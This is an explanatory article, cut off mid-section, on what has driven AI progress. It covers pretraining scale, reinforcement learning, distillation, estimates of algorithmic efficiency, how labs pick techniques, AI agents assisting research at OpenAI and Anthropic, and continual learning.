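GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, became the main example of disappointing returns from larger pretraining. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch expected compute to rise again with GPT-6. OpenAI has not published the figures that would confirm either change.

DeepSeek almost tripled its pretraining compute between V3 and V4-Pro, during the period when RL was supposedly becoming the main driver of progress. According to its reports, DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion. Each token uses only part of the network, 37 billion parameters in V3 and 49 billion in V4-Pro. At six FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro.

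The larger training run mainly improved the model's knowledge. DeepSeek compared V4-Pro's base model with that of V3.2, which is the same size as V3. On a verified version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the score rose from 28.3% to 55.2%. On FACTS Parametric, another test of knowledge, it rose from 27.1% to 62.6%. The MATH score rose by only 4 points, and the score on BigCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 63.9% to 59.2%.

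DeepSeek also made pretraining more efficient. The smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 32 trillion tokens, so by the same rule its pretraining took about a quarter less compute than V3's. V4-Flash's base model still beat V3.2's on most tests, which DeepSeek credits to better architecture, data and training methods.

The finished V4 models suggest that pretraining and test-time compute aren't fully interchangeable. V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget, but it remained behind on knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. A longer chain of thought can help a model use what it knows, but can't easily supply facts it never learned.

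Larger runs also bring engineering problems. Ultra's pretraining became unstable twice. Nvidia traced the first failure, at about 8 trillion tokens, to a reduction in numerical precision. It never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion, and responded by ending the run early, at 20 trillion tokens. The early stop is therefore little evidence about whether more text would have improved the model.

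These runs are still small by the standards of the largest American companies. V4-Pro's pretraining took about a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. DeepSeek's growth can't show whether a company already training at GPT-4.5's scale would gain as much from tripling its pretraining.

### What changed in RL's role

In their published recipes, developers have added other training methods alongside RL and changed where they use it. DeepSeek trained R1 directly with RL. For V4, it uses RL to train specialist models, then distills their abilities into the released model. Xiaomi and Nvidia also train many of their specialists with RL, but they apply RL to the released model as well, Nvidia before distillation and Xiaomi during it.

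RL is harder to replace than on-policy distillation. A developer that gave up on-policy distillation could return to mixed RL, which Nvidia used in December 2025, though it would probably lose some performance in individual fields. Giving up RL would deprive the developer of most of the best teacher models in maths, programming and tool use, unless it could use another company's model or reasoning traces.

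Distillation could count as a new technique if the test is the immediate source of the training signal, which it changes from a program to another model. RLVR counted as a step by a similar standard. But the teacher's advantage often comes from earlier RL. Although the reports show students combining and sometimes modestly exceeding their teachers' abilities, they give no example of distillation producing a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1.

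This evidence comes almost entirely from companies that release their models' weights. Lambert's slides list the latest GPT models among those that use multi-teacher distillation, but they cite no document from OpenAI. Closed developers publish too little for outsiders to tell whether they use the same recipe, how much RL goes into their specialist models, or whether they have added an undisclosed stage.

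## Whether past progress came from one method or many

AI training in 2026 combines larger pretraining runs, RL, imitation and distillation, but people who agree on this still disagree about what drove progress. Some credit growth in computing power and see every technique as a way of using it. Others credit a short series of distinct techniques, or a large number of small improvements. If compute is the driver, progress should continue for as long as companies can buy more of it. If progress depends on a series of distinct techniques, it could stall until someone finds the next one. A steady flow of small improvements wouldn't depend on any one discovery.

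### Compute as the single driver

*The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Sutton (2019), argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer chess researchers had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In his account, building in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search or learning.

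Sutton's examples include several changes of technique. In speech recognition, statistical models displaced methods based on hand-written knowledge about words and the vocal tract, and deep learning came later. He claims that the techniques that work best in the long run are those that keep improving as computation gets cheaper. Pretraining and RL both do, so he could count the move from one to the other as a continuation of the same trend.

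In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), attributes progress in machine intelligence to increasing computing power. He sees new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling" because, he says, meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go together with access to compute. OpenAI adopted this view around 2017, after several of its projects had improved steadily with scale, and then concentrated on a few directions it could scale up a long way.

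The correlation Pachocki describes has other possible explanations. The companies with the most compute also employ many of the best-paid researchers, and a company that makes a discovery can raise money for more chips. Compute could also be necessary for finding a technique without making the discovery inevitable.

### New techniques and small improvements

Amodei's distinction between shifting a scaling curve and changing what developers scale up is compatible with both of the other accounts. He says companies regularly find small compute multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally very large ones of about 10x. In January 2025 he guessed that these combined to give about 4x a year. Eight 1.2x improvements would be enough (1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3), and so would two 2x improvements.

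The size of a gain doesn't show which kind of innovation produced it. Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from early reasoning models, about 10x, is no larger than Amodei's "very large" multipliers. A new kind of scaling differs from other innovations because developers can keep investing in it after the first gain. After the first reasoning models, companies increased RL compute enormously and continued to see gains.

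### How growth accounting works

Economists divide a country's growth into the parts due to labour and capital and a remainder they attribute to productivity. AI researchers do something similar with effective compute:

E = A × F, so log E = log F + log A.

F is the compute used in training. A is software efficiency, the factor by which current methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, compared with an older method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "software" rather than "algorithms" because A also includes better data.

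Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency grows 3x. Effective compute then grows 12x a year, and training compute accounts for log 4 / log 12, or 56%, of that growth. If software efficiency instead grows 10x a year, training compute's share drops to 38%. Any estimate of how much progress came from compute therefore depends on the growth rate of software efficiency, which nobody can observe directly.

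One way to estimate A is to choose a level of ability and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Another is to use data from many AI models to fit a statistical relationship between ability, compute and time. Comparisons of algorithmic and hardware progress are older than language models. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. In many of these fields, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware.

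*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) became the standard reference for language models. It estimates that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about 3x a year between 2012 and 2023, or 22,000-fold in total. Training compute grew about ten-millionfold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 38% of the combined growth and compute for 62%.

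The method assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill later argued that this could bias the result, and Epoch AI reports that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Even a correct total wouldn't show whether the growth came from a few large changes or thousands of small ones.

### Which changes produced the gains of 2012–2023

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablation experiments to investigate whether past progress came from one method or many. In an ablation, researchers change or remove one component of a system and measure the effect. The team varied the activation function, representation of word order, normalization, learning-rate schedule and optimizer in small transformers, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction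 error.

Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than 2x. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, gives 21.7x over the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older kind of network. Making all the changes together gave a measured gain of only 7.9x. Improvements can overlap, so combining the gains reported in separate papers can exaggerate progress.

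The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9x at one level of error to 29x at a lower one. By contrast, as compute increased, a modern transformer and one without the main refinements made since 2017 improved at almost the same rate, so the refinements were worth about as much at every size tested.

One other change, to the rule for balancing model size against training text, mattered more at larger scale. The 2020 "Kaplan" rule, named after its first author, was to add parameters faster than training text as compute grew. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule was to increase both at the same rate. The table shows the estimated gains from this change at the scale of typical notable models in 2023.

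| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of explained gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other changes together | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total explained | 3,360x | 100% |

The 2024 estimate of 22,000x is 6.5 times this total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) and many small innovations they didn't test could account for the gap. Errors in their extrapolation could also contribute to it.

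That extrapolation is the study's main weakness. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's discussion of an earlier version. The 2023 figures apply to about 10²² FLOP, five orders of magnitude higher. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates the transformer's advantage at large scale to be only 10x to 50x. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling rates by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the gain. They acknowledge that LSTMs might have scaled better with more careful tuning.

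If the results hold, they count against the idea that many small improvements drove pretraining efficiency. It is harder to tell whether compute or a series of techniques drove it. Two changes of method account for 88% of the explained gain, but they became so important only because companies kept using more compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the efficiency progress since 2012 might amount to only 20x, less than the 32x hardware gain over a decade.

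The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Transformers that use mixture of experts pass each token through only part of the network. In a series of ever larger models of this kind, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about 2x, so its growth rate is zero.

### The part played by data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which others consider the larger source of gains. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up and says genuinely algorithmic changes have played a bigger part more recently.

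In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better data with those from better model designs. They paired public model designs with public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on these combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with 2025 data improved efficiency 12.0x, while replacing the 2019 model design improved it 3.7x. Most of the data gain came from better selection of web pages, since the newer collections were mainly filtered versions of the same archive.

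Multiplying the two gains gives 44x, but the measured gain from changing both was about 15x over the six years (1.57x a year), so these improvements overlapped too.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. Many design changes kept large training runs from becoming unstable or too slow. Their main benefit was to make more compute usable, which an experiment with tiny models can't measure. Careful data filtering may also help small models most, because large ones can absorb more text of mixed quality. Both points suggest that data's share of the progress would be lower at the largest scale.

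The view that progress came from many improvements fits better data more easily than it fits the transformer, since developers can keep refining filters and adding sources. But the experiment compares whole datasets, so it doesn't show whether a few filtering methods produced most of the gain.

### Why recent estimates differ so widely

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of ability and modelled it as

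C = k log F + b,

where C is ability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, on the assumption that models within a family differ only in scale. Averaged over the families, k is 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

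The result depends heavily on k. With the Llama 2 family, k is 0.20 and the gain is 4x a year. With Llama 3.1, k is 0.12 and the gain is 20x a year. When k is lower, compute explains less of the improvement and software explains more. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues reject.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published much higher estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks how quickly the least compute needed to reach each of several benchmark levels fell from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x. Rates for individual levels ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year, and some were based on only two or three models.

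A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. A rerun without them gave the same median and a weighted average of 44x. The wide spread remains a problem. MIRI's overall estimate for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

| Estimate | What it covers | Annual gain in efficiency |
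|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public designs and data, small pretraining runs | 1.57x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, relative to an LSTM, extrapolated | 2.1x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pretraining | 6x |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, including post-training | 16x–60x |

Much of the range comes from measuring different things. MIRI deliberately measures how quickly later developers can match an ability that another developer has already reached. The later developers can train on the leader's outputs, but MIRI doesn't count the leader's compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. That counts as a 33x gain, even though it didn't produce a more capable model than the teacher. Reasoning training also lowers the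 training compute needed to reach a given score, but increases the compute needed for each answer.

Estimates that agree may not confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates with halving times of six to eight months describe different processes. Two are about training, and the third is about the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly because of distillation.

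There is little evidence about the trend in post-training gains, even though companies put most of their effort into post-training after 2024. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, usually found gains of 5x to 30x from a single technique, according to Epoch AI. The later estimate for reasoning models falls within that range. Epoch AI lists only one annual rate, an informal estimate of 3x that Anthropic gave without explanation.

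### How two techniques can make one smooth curve

A simple model shows why the trend in the best score can't decide between the accounts. Suppose that an older and a newer technique each add up to 50 points to a model's score. The compute devoted to each grows tenfold a year, and each follows the S-curve from the RL scaling experiments, with a steepness B of 0.3. The older technique reaches half its ceiling in year 3 and the newer one in year 7:

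older = 50 / (1 + 2^(3−t)), newer = 50 / (1 + 2^(7−t)).

| Year | Older technique | Newer technique | Total score | Gain in the year | Newer technique's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 1.5 | 18.2 | | |
| 3 | 25.0 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 9.8 | 15% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 5.6 | 38.9 | 10.9 | 24% |
| 5 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 11.1 | 40% |
| 6 | 44.4 | 16.7 | 61.1 | 11.1 | 60% |
| 7 | 47.1 | 25.0 | 72.1 | 10.9 | 76% |
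| 8 | 48.5 | 33.3 | 81.8 | 9.8 | 85% |

The total score rises by 10 or 11 points every year, while the newer technique's share of that gain grows from 15% to 85%. In year 8, the score would rise by only 1.4 points without the newer technique.

The other accounts produce almost the same totals. A single technique with a ceiling of 100, following 100 / (1 + 1.65^(5−t)), stays within 1.2 points of those totals in every year shown. Many small improvements that together add 10.6 points a year stay within one point of them. Benchmark scores are rarely accurate enough to tell these curves apart.

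The smoothness depends on when the newer technique matures. If it reached half its ceiling in year 11 instead of year 7, annual gains would fall from about 8.5 points to 4 before recovering, and the steps would be easy to see. Developers therefore have good reason to start on a new technique before gains from the old one run out. According to Pachocki, OpenAI had its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023, only months after it released GPT-4 and well before GPT-4.5's disappointing results.

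Compute for a new technique also can't grow tenfold a year forever, so Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), like Epoch AI, allowed for a slowdown once RL had caught up. In the model, when compute grows more slowly, the newer technique takes more years to approach the same ceiling, so annual gains shrink.

### When one technique depends on the other

The model so far treats the two contributions as independent, which is unrealistic for pretraining and RL, since RL needs a capable base model.

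Suppose instead that the newer technique can add at most as many points as the older one has already provided:

newer = older / (1 + 2^(7−t)).

Between years 3 and 8, the total score rises from 26.5 to 80.8, a gain of 54.3 points. The gain would have been 24.9 points if only the older technique had advanced after year 3, and 15.2 if only the newer one had. The remaining 14.3 points depend on progress in both.

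There is no uniquely correct way to divide those 14.3 points. Stopping the older technique at its year-3 level would reduce the total gain by 39.1 points, and stopping the newer one would reduce it by 29.5. If each technique were credited with its full reduction, the credits would add up to 68.6 points for a gain of 54.3. Supporters of pretraining and supporters of RL could therefore each cite a correct calculation that gives their technique most of the credit.

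The transformer's estimated 352x advantage also needed both the new architecture and the growth in compute, so supporters of either Sutton's account or the series account can claim it. Part of their disagreement is therefore about how to share credit for a joint gain, and more data will not resolve that part.

### What could tell the accounts apart

The rest of the disagreement is about what would have happened otherwise, which experiments can address. If compute is the main driver of progress, new methods should add little when compute stays fixed. Epoch AI observes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. That counts against a strict version of the view that compute drives progress, although companies' total compute, including compute for experiments, was still growing.

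Researchers could distinguish between the other two accounts by removing methods from a current recipe one at a time, at several levels of compute. If a few techniques produced most of the progress, a few of the removals should make the model much worse, and the effect should grow with scale. If many small improvements produced it, each removal should have little effect, but removing all of them together should have a large one. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a few techniques produced most of the progress in pretraining up to 2023. A comparable experiment for later models would have to start from base models of several sizes, with and without RL, and few groups outside the largest companies could afford it.

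Hindsight may make the view that progress came from a series of techniques look stronger than it is, because people who list the steps already know which techniques worked. A list of coming breakthroughs written in 2023 might well have included process reward models and tree search, which DeepSeek later tried and dropped. Gundlach and colleagues also note that a technique whose value grows with scale can look unremarkable in early, small experiments. Researchers may therefore recognise such a technique's importance only after a large training run.

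Looking for accelerations in the trend is an unreliable way to tell whether a new method drove progress. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data that contained no accelerations, it reported one in 38% of cases on average. They also found that extending the existing trend from September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, would have only slightly underestimated progress over the following year, even without taking RL into account.

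A fairer test would define a step in advance. The definition could require a compute-equivalent gain of at least 5x on tasks chosen beforehand, using the same compute per answer, with further gains as developers spend more on the method. Researchers would apply it to every new method published in a given year, including the failures. RL for reasoning would easily meet the requirement for further gains, but its roughly 10x gain came with much longer answers, and it might fall below 5x at equal answer length. Supporters of the series account would have to decide whether longer thinking is part of the technique or a separate use of compute.

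## How laboratories find and choose the next technique

A laboratory has to decide which methods deserve a large training run before it knows which ones will matter. RL for reasoning is the best-known recent case, though most of what outsiders know about its discovery comes from its discoverer, OpenAI.

### How OpenAI came to train reasoning models

Pachocki traces OpenAI's reasoning models to a research project called RLSlow. In mid-2023, it produced the first results that made him confident OpenAI could scale up training models to form their own chains of thought. He and a colleague stayed at the office that night, thinking about what it would mean to see machines smarter than themselves. OpenAI released o1-preview about 15 months later. o1 was also called Strawberry, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. RLSlow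 may have been only one part of the work behind o1.

The general idea was widely known. Sequoia Capital calls the combination of language models with the kind of RL used in AlphaGo a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. Noam Brown, a member of the o1 team, had previously worked on poker programs. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) recalls that an annual contest between poker programs became a competition to build ever larger models. In 2015 his university's program still lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands. He presents reasoning models as a way to scale up test-time compute, which could grow a lot because a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a cent.

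OpenAI had also bet on several directions earlier. Around 2017, its projects that improved steadily with scale included self-play (in which a program learns by playing against itself), robotics and recurrent networks trained to model language. Pachocki considers the language work the most important "in retrospect", since it led to the GPT models.

Outsiders could check o1's release date and scores, but the project's name, the date of the first results and their effect on OpenAI's plans come from Pachocki's account. He wrote it three years later, when the approach had already succeeded. He gives no scores or model sizes for RLSlow and doesn't mention rival projects that OpenAI dropped, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI picked the right direction from a few candidates or from dozens.

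DeepSeek took a different route, developing GRPO for a small maths model in 2024, before o1 came out, and then trying RL on larger and larger base models until it worked. But R1 appeared four months after o1, and OpenAI had already published curves showing competitors that longer RL runs improved performance. R1 is therefore good evidence that a second company could build a reasoning model by its own methods, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek would have risked a large run if OpenAI hadn't gone first.

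### From a small experiment to the main training run

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its staff work, describes research as a process for getting an improvement into one of the company's core models. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations to measure it, and build the software to test it at scale. They look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, then add the ideas that work to a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest.

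Laboratories start with small experiments because large ones take too much compute to run on every idea. Suppose a laboratory has 200 ideas, 10 of which would improve its main model. A small test uses 1 unit of compute, a medium one 10 and a large one 100. The small and medium tests each pass 80% of the useful ideas and 10% of the useless ones. After the small tests, 8 useful and 19 useless ideas remain, and after the medium tests, about 6 useful and 2 useless. Testing those 8 at large scale brings the total to about 1,300 units, compared with 20,000 for testing all 200 that way. However, the small and medium tests wrongly reject about four of the ten useful ideas.

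Tests on small models are most likely to reject good ideas that work only on large models, because those ideas fail however carefully researchers run the tests. A laboratory that judged RL by DeepSeek's first attempts, which used small models, would have dropped it.

Researchers try to reduce this risk by running each method at several sizes and fitting a curve to predict how it would behave at a larger one. Khatri and colleagues did this for RL, though they could check their forecasts only over a two- to threefold increase in compute. Pachocki says OpenAI works hard to make testable predictions, but that its large training runs are still experiments that sometimes produce surprising results.

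### What makes a method worth scaling

Laboratories judge a method mainly by whether it keeps improving with more compute, which is why Pachocki speaks of "very scalable directions". RL for reasoning passed this test early, but DeepSeek's attempts with process reward models and tree search did not.

Developers also favour methods that help with many tasks. OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but Pachocki says the company has chosen not to because it considers automated AI research and alignment more urgent. A technique may therefore be missing from released models only because the developer had other priorities.

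A new method spreads faster if it runs on the chips and software a company already has. RL for reasoning ran on existing systems because most of its work is generating text, just as a chatbot does when it answers users. On-policy distillation could then reuse most of the RL software. A method that needed a new kind of network, or a separately updated copy of the model for every user, would have to offer a larger gain to justify rebuilding those systems.

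A laboratory that selects methods by their benchmark scores will tend to keep those that improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. Pachocki acknowledges that current algorithms generally do this. A method that mainly improved judgement or long-range planning could be valuable and still look unimpressive in a small test.

### How much compute goes to the search

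Epoch AI estimates that final training runs take only a small part of companies' research compute. The split was similar in the RL scaling study by Khatri and colleagues, which used far less compute overall. Its longest run took at most a quarter of the project's GPU-hours.

Researchers readily find other uses for compute when work on one model is restricted, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. After the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons, compute for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week. Compute for RL on other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. By these figures, Astra-class work had been using only about a quarter of the RL compute OpenAI analysed, although earlier restrictions had already reduced its share.

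Searching for a new technique is expensive, which favours rich companies, but copying one costs much less. DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero was inexpensive, and o1 had already removed much of the uncertainty about whether RL would work. The laboratory that finds the next technique may therefore have little time to profit from it unless it can keep the method secret.

### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

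Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Now, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

His reason is that "the scale is so big" already. When training runs were small, a company could count on improving its models by enlarging them. Now each tenfold increase costs far more, for RL as well as for pretraining, so a better method would be worth more than a slightly larger run.

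Many researchers who doubt that scaling is enough also point to how little experience people need to learn. Transformer's writer passed her driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads. This comparison overstates the gap, because a teenager starts driving lessons with years of experience of seeing and moving. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that better ways of learning exist, though it doesn't show how hard they will be to find.

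The usual reply is that scaling still works. According to Transformer, there is little hard evidence that it will stop working soon, and language models may reach artificial general intelligence, on some definition, before any alternative matures. In slides, Brown attributes progress from 2019 to 2026 primarily to more data and compute. Pachocki expects jumps in ability over the next few years at least as large as those since 2023 if development continues on its current path. He bases this on internal results, which outsiders can't check, and his company has invested a great deal in that path.

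Sutskever's periods describe where most of the money went better than when discoveries happened. The transformer dates from 2017, within his age of research, but RLSlow produced its results in 2023, in the middle of his age of scaling. Laboratories were looking for new methods throughout, so a return to research would mean using a larger share of compute for that search. Sutskever's mention of "big computers" suggests that he expects it to need a lot of compute.

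### The new research companies

Some researchers have left the large companies to look for a different method. *The Economist* counted 29 of these "neolabs" founded over two years, with combined funding of $23 billion, as Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35% of them, or ten at most, had released a commercial offering. Slightly more than half had published code, often only as a research demonstration.

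The money is probably concentrated in a few companies. SSI has raised a reported $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, and Thinking Machines has raised $2 billion. If *The Economist*'s total includes both in full, the two companies account for 43% of it, and the other 27 have raised an average of about $480 million. That is enough to run many experiments, but not to compete with the largest developers for long.

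Some investors evidently consider a new technique possible, but they could invest this much even if they thought it unlikely. At SSI's reported valuation of $32 billion, an investor would break even on average if the company had a 5% chance of becoming worth $640 billion and were otherwise worthless. Investors may also be betting on a famous founder, or on a larger company buying the team. Nvidia has a further motive, since AI laboratories buy its chips.

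Some of these companies still work with current methods. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service for customising existing models, and its best-known research helped to popularise on-policy distillation. According to Transformer, most of the start-ups that want to move beyond language models are working on RL or on world models, which learn to predict how an environment behaves. At least one hasn't disclosed its approach. The $23 billion total therefore can't be read as a forecast that another technique will replace RL.

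The small number of products is equally ambiguous. OpenAI needed about 15 months to get from RLSlow's results to o1-preview, even though it already had a capable base model and a large computing budget. A company founded in 2025 without either could be making good progress and still have nothing to sell.

### AI agents in AI research

AI developers increasingly use their own models to do research, which could speed up the search for techniques. The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

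OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learned to give agents more suitable tasks, the success rate would rise even with the same model. The rates also differ greatly between kinds of work. The table combines figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, Infobae and a Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others.

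| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

The low rate for building environments matters for RL in particular.

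Even so, OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of computing on them a day at the company's public prices, and the top tenth of users each used at least about $23,000 worth. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's members, or 30% of its computing power, for three months to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers see agents as a substitute for a good deal of human labour.

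Most of the research work that AI agents do is execution. OpenAI's September report found that very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning, and that people set priorities and judged which results to pursue. In March, Pachocki said that AI could do in a weekend experiments that used to take him a week of coding, but that he wouldn't let it "design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. TechRadar also lists research judgement and experiment planning among the agents' weaknesses, and notes that their apparently finished work can contain errors that take people a long time to correct.

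Faster execution can still speed up discovery, because researchers can test more ideas in the same time. Experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, though the company's computing power had also grown. Compute limits the speedup. In the example of the 200 ideas, using agents to test 400 would double the compute needed, from about 1,300 units to 2,600. Agents would save compute only if they helped researchers drop bad ideas before testing them, which takes the kind of judgement agents still lack.

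Estimates for Anthropic show a similar gap between faster work and faster progress. Staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But METR's central estimate was that the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before. If half the work of improving a model became 12 times as fast and the other half stayed the same, all of it together would take 1/2 + 1/24, or 54%, of the original time, a speed-up of 1.85x. The staff may also have overestimated their gains.

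METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the comparison includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also cautions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted was open to several interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view in a post, writing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

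OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own index has risen by 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. The two indexes use different tests, so the gap may not reflect a real acceleration. An average over more than a year could also hide a recent acceleration.

The most direct evidence on who finds new techniques comes from OpenAI's interviews with its researchers. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas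 they named to people. RL is part of post-training, so OpenAI has not yet reported an agent supplying a central idea in the area that produced reasoning models.

One pretraining researcher told OpenAI he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in choosing ideas for long. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But OpenAI's interviews rely on people remembering where an idea came from, which is difficult after weeks of discussion with an agent. A laboratory could get better evidence by recording who proposed each idea before testing it, then comparing how often human and AI proposals reached the core training run.

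## Continual learning as the proposed next step

The agents that help with research at OpenAI finish each task with the same parameters they started with. An agent that spends a week working out how a team's software behaves has to work it out again the next week, unless it kept notes or the company retrained the model. With continual learning, a model would keep what it learns after release without losing what it already knew. Many researchers see the lack of this ability as a major obstacle to general-purpose AI, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. That makes continual learning a leading candidate to follow RL.

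### Three meanings of the term

Some people use "continual learning" to mean giving a model notes and a long context. The model's parameters stay fixed, but software saves text from earlier sessions and later puts the relevant parts back into the context window, which is why Claude can seem to remember a user.

Others use "continual learning" to mean periodic retraining on usage data. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory sells a platform for this. A customer takes an open-weight model, connects the platform to its work applications and collects data on how well the model performs. The platform then retrains the model automatically. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, uses the platform to train models on the finer points of contract analysis. The model retains what it learns this way, but users get a fixed version between rounds of retraining.

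The most demanding definition of continual learning requires a model's parameters to change during use. A model that read a manual in the morning could then answer questions about it in the afternoon without any of the text in its context window.

### Why new learning erases old

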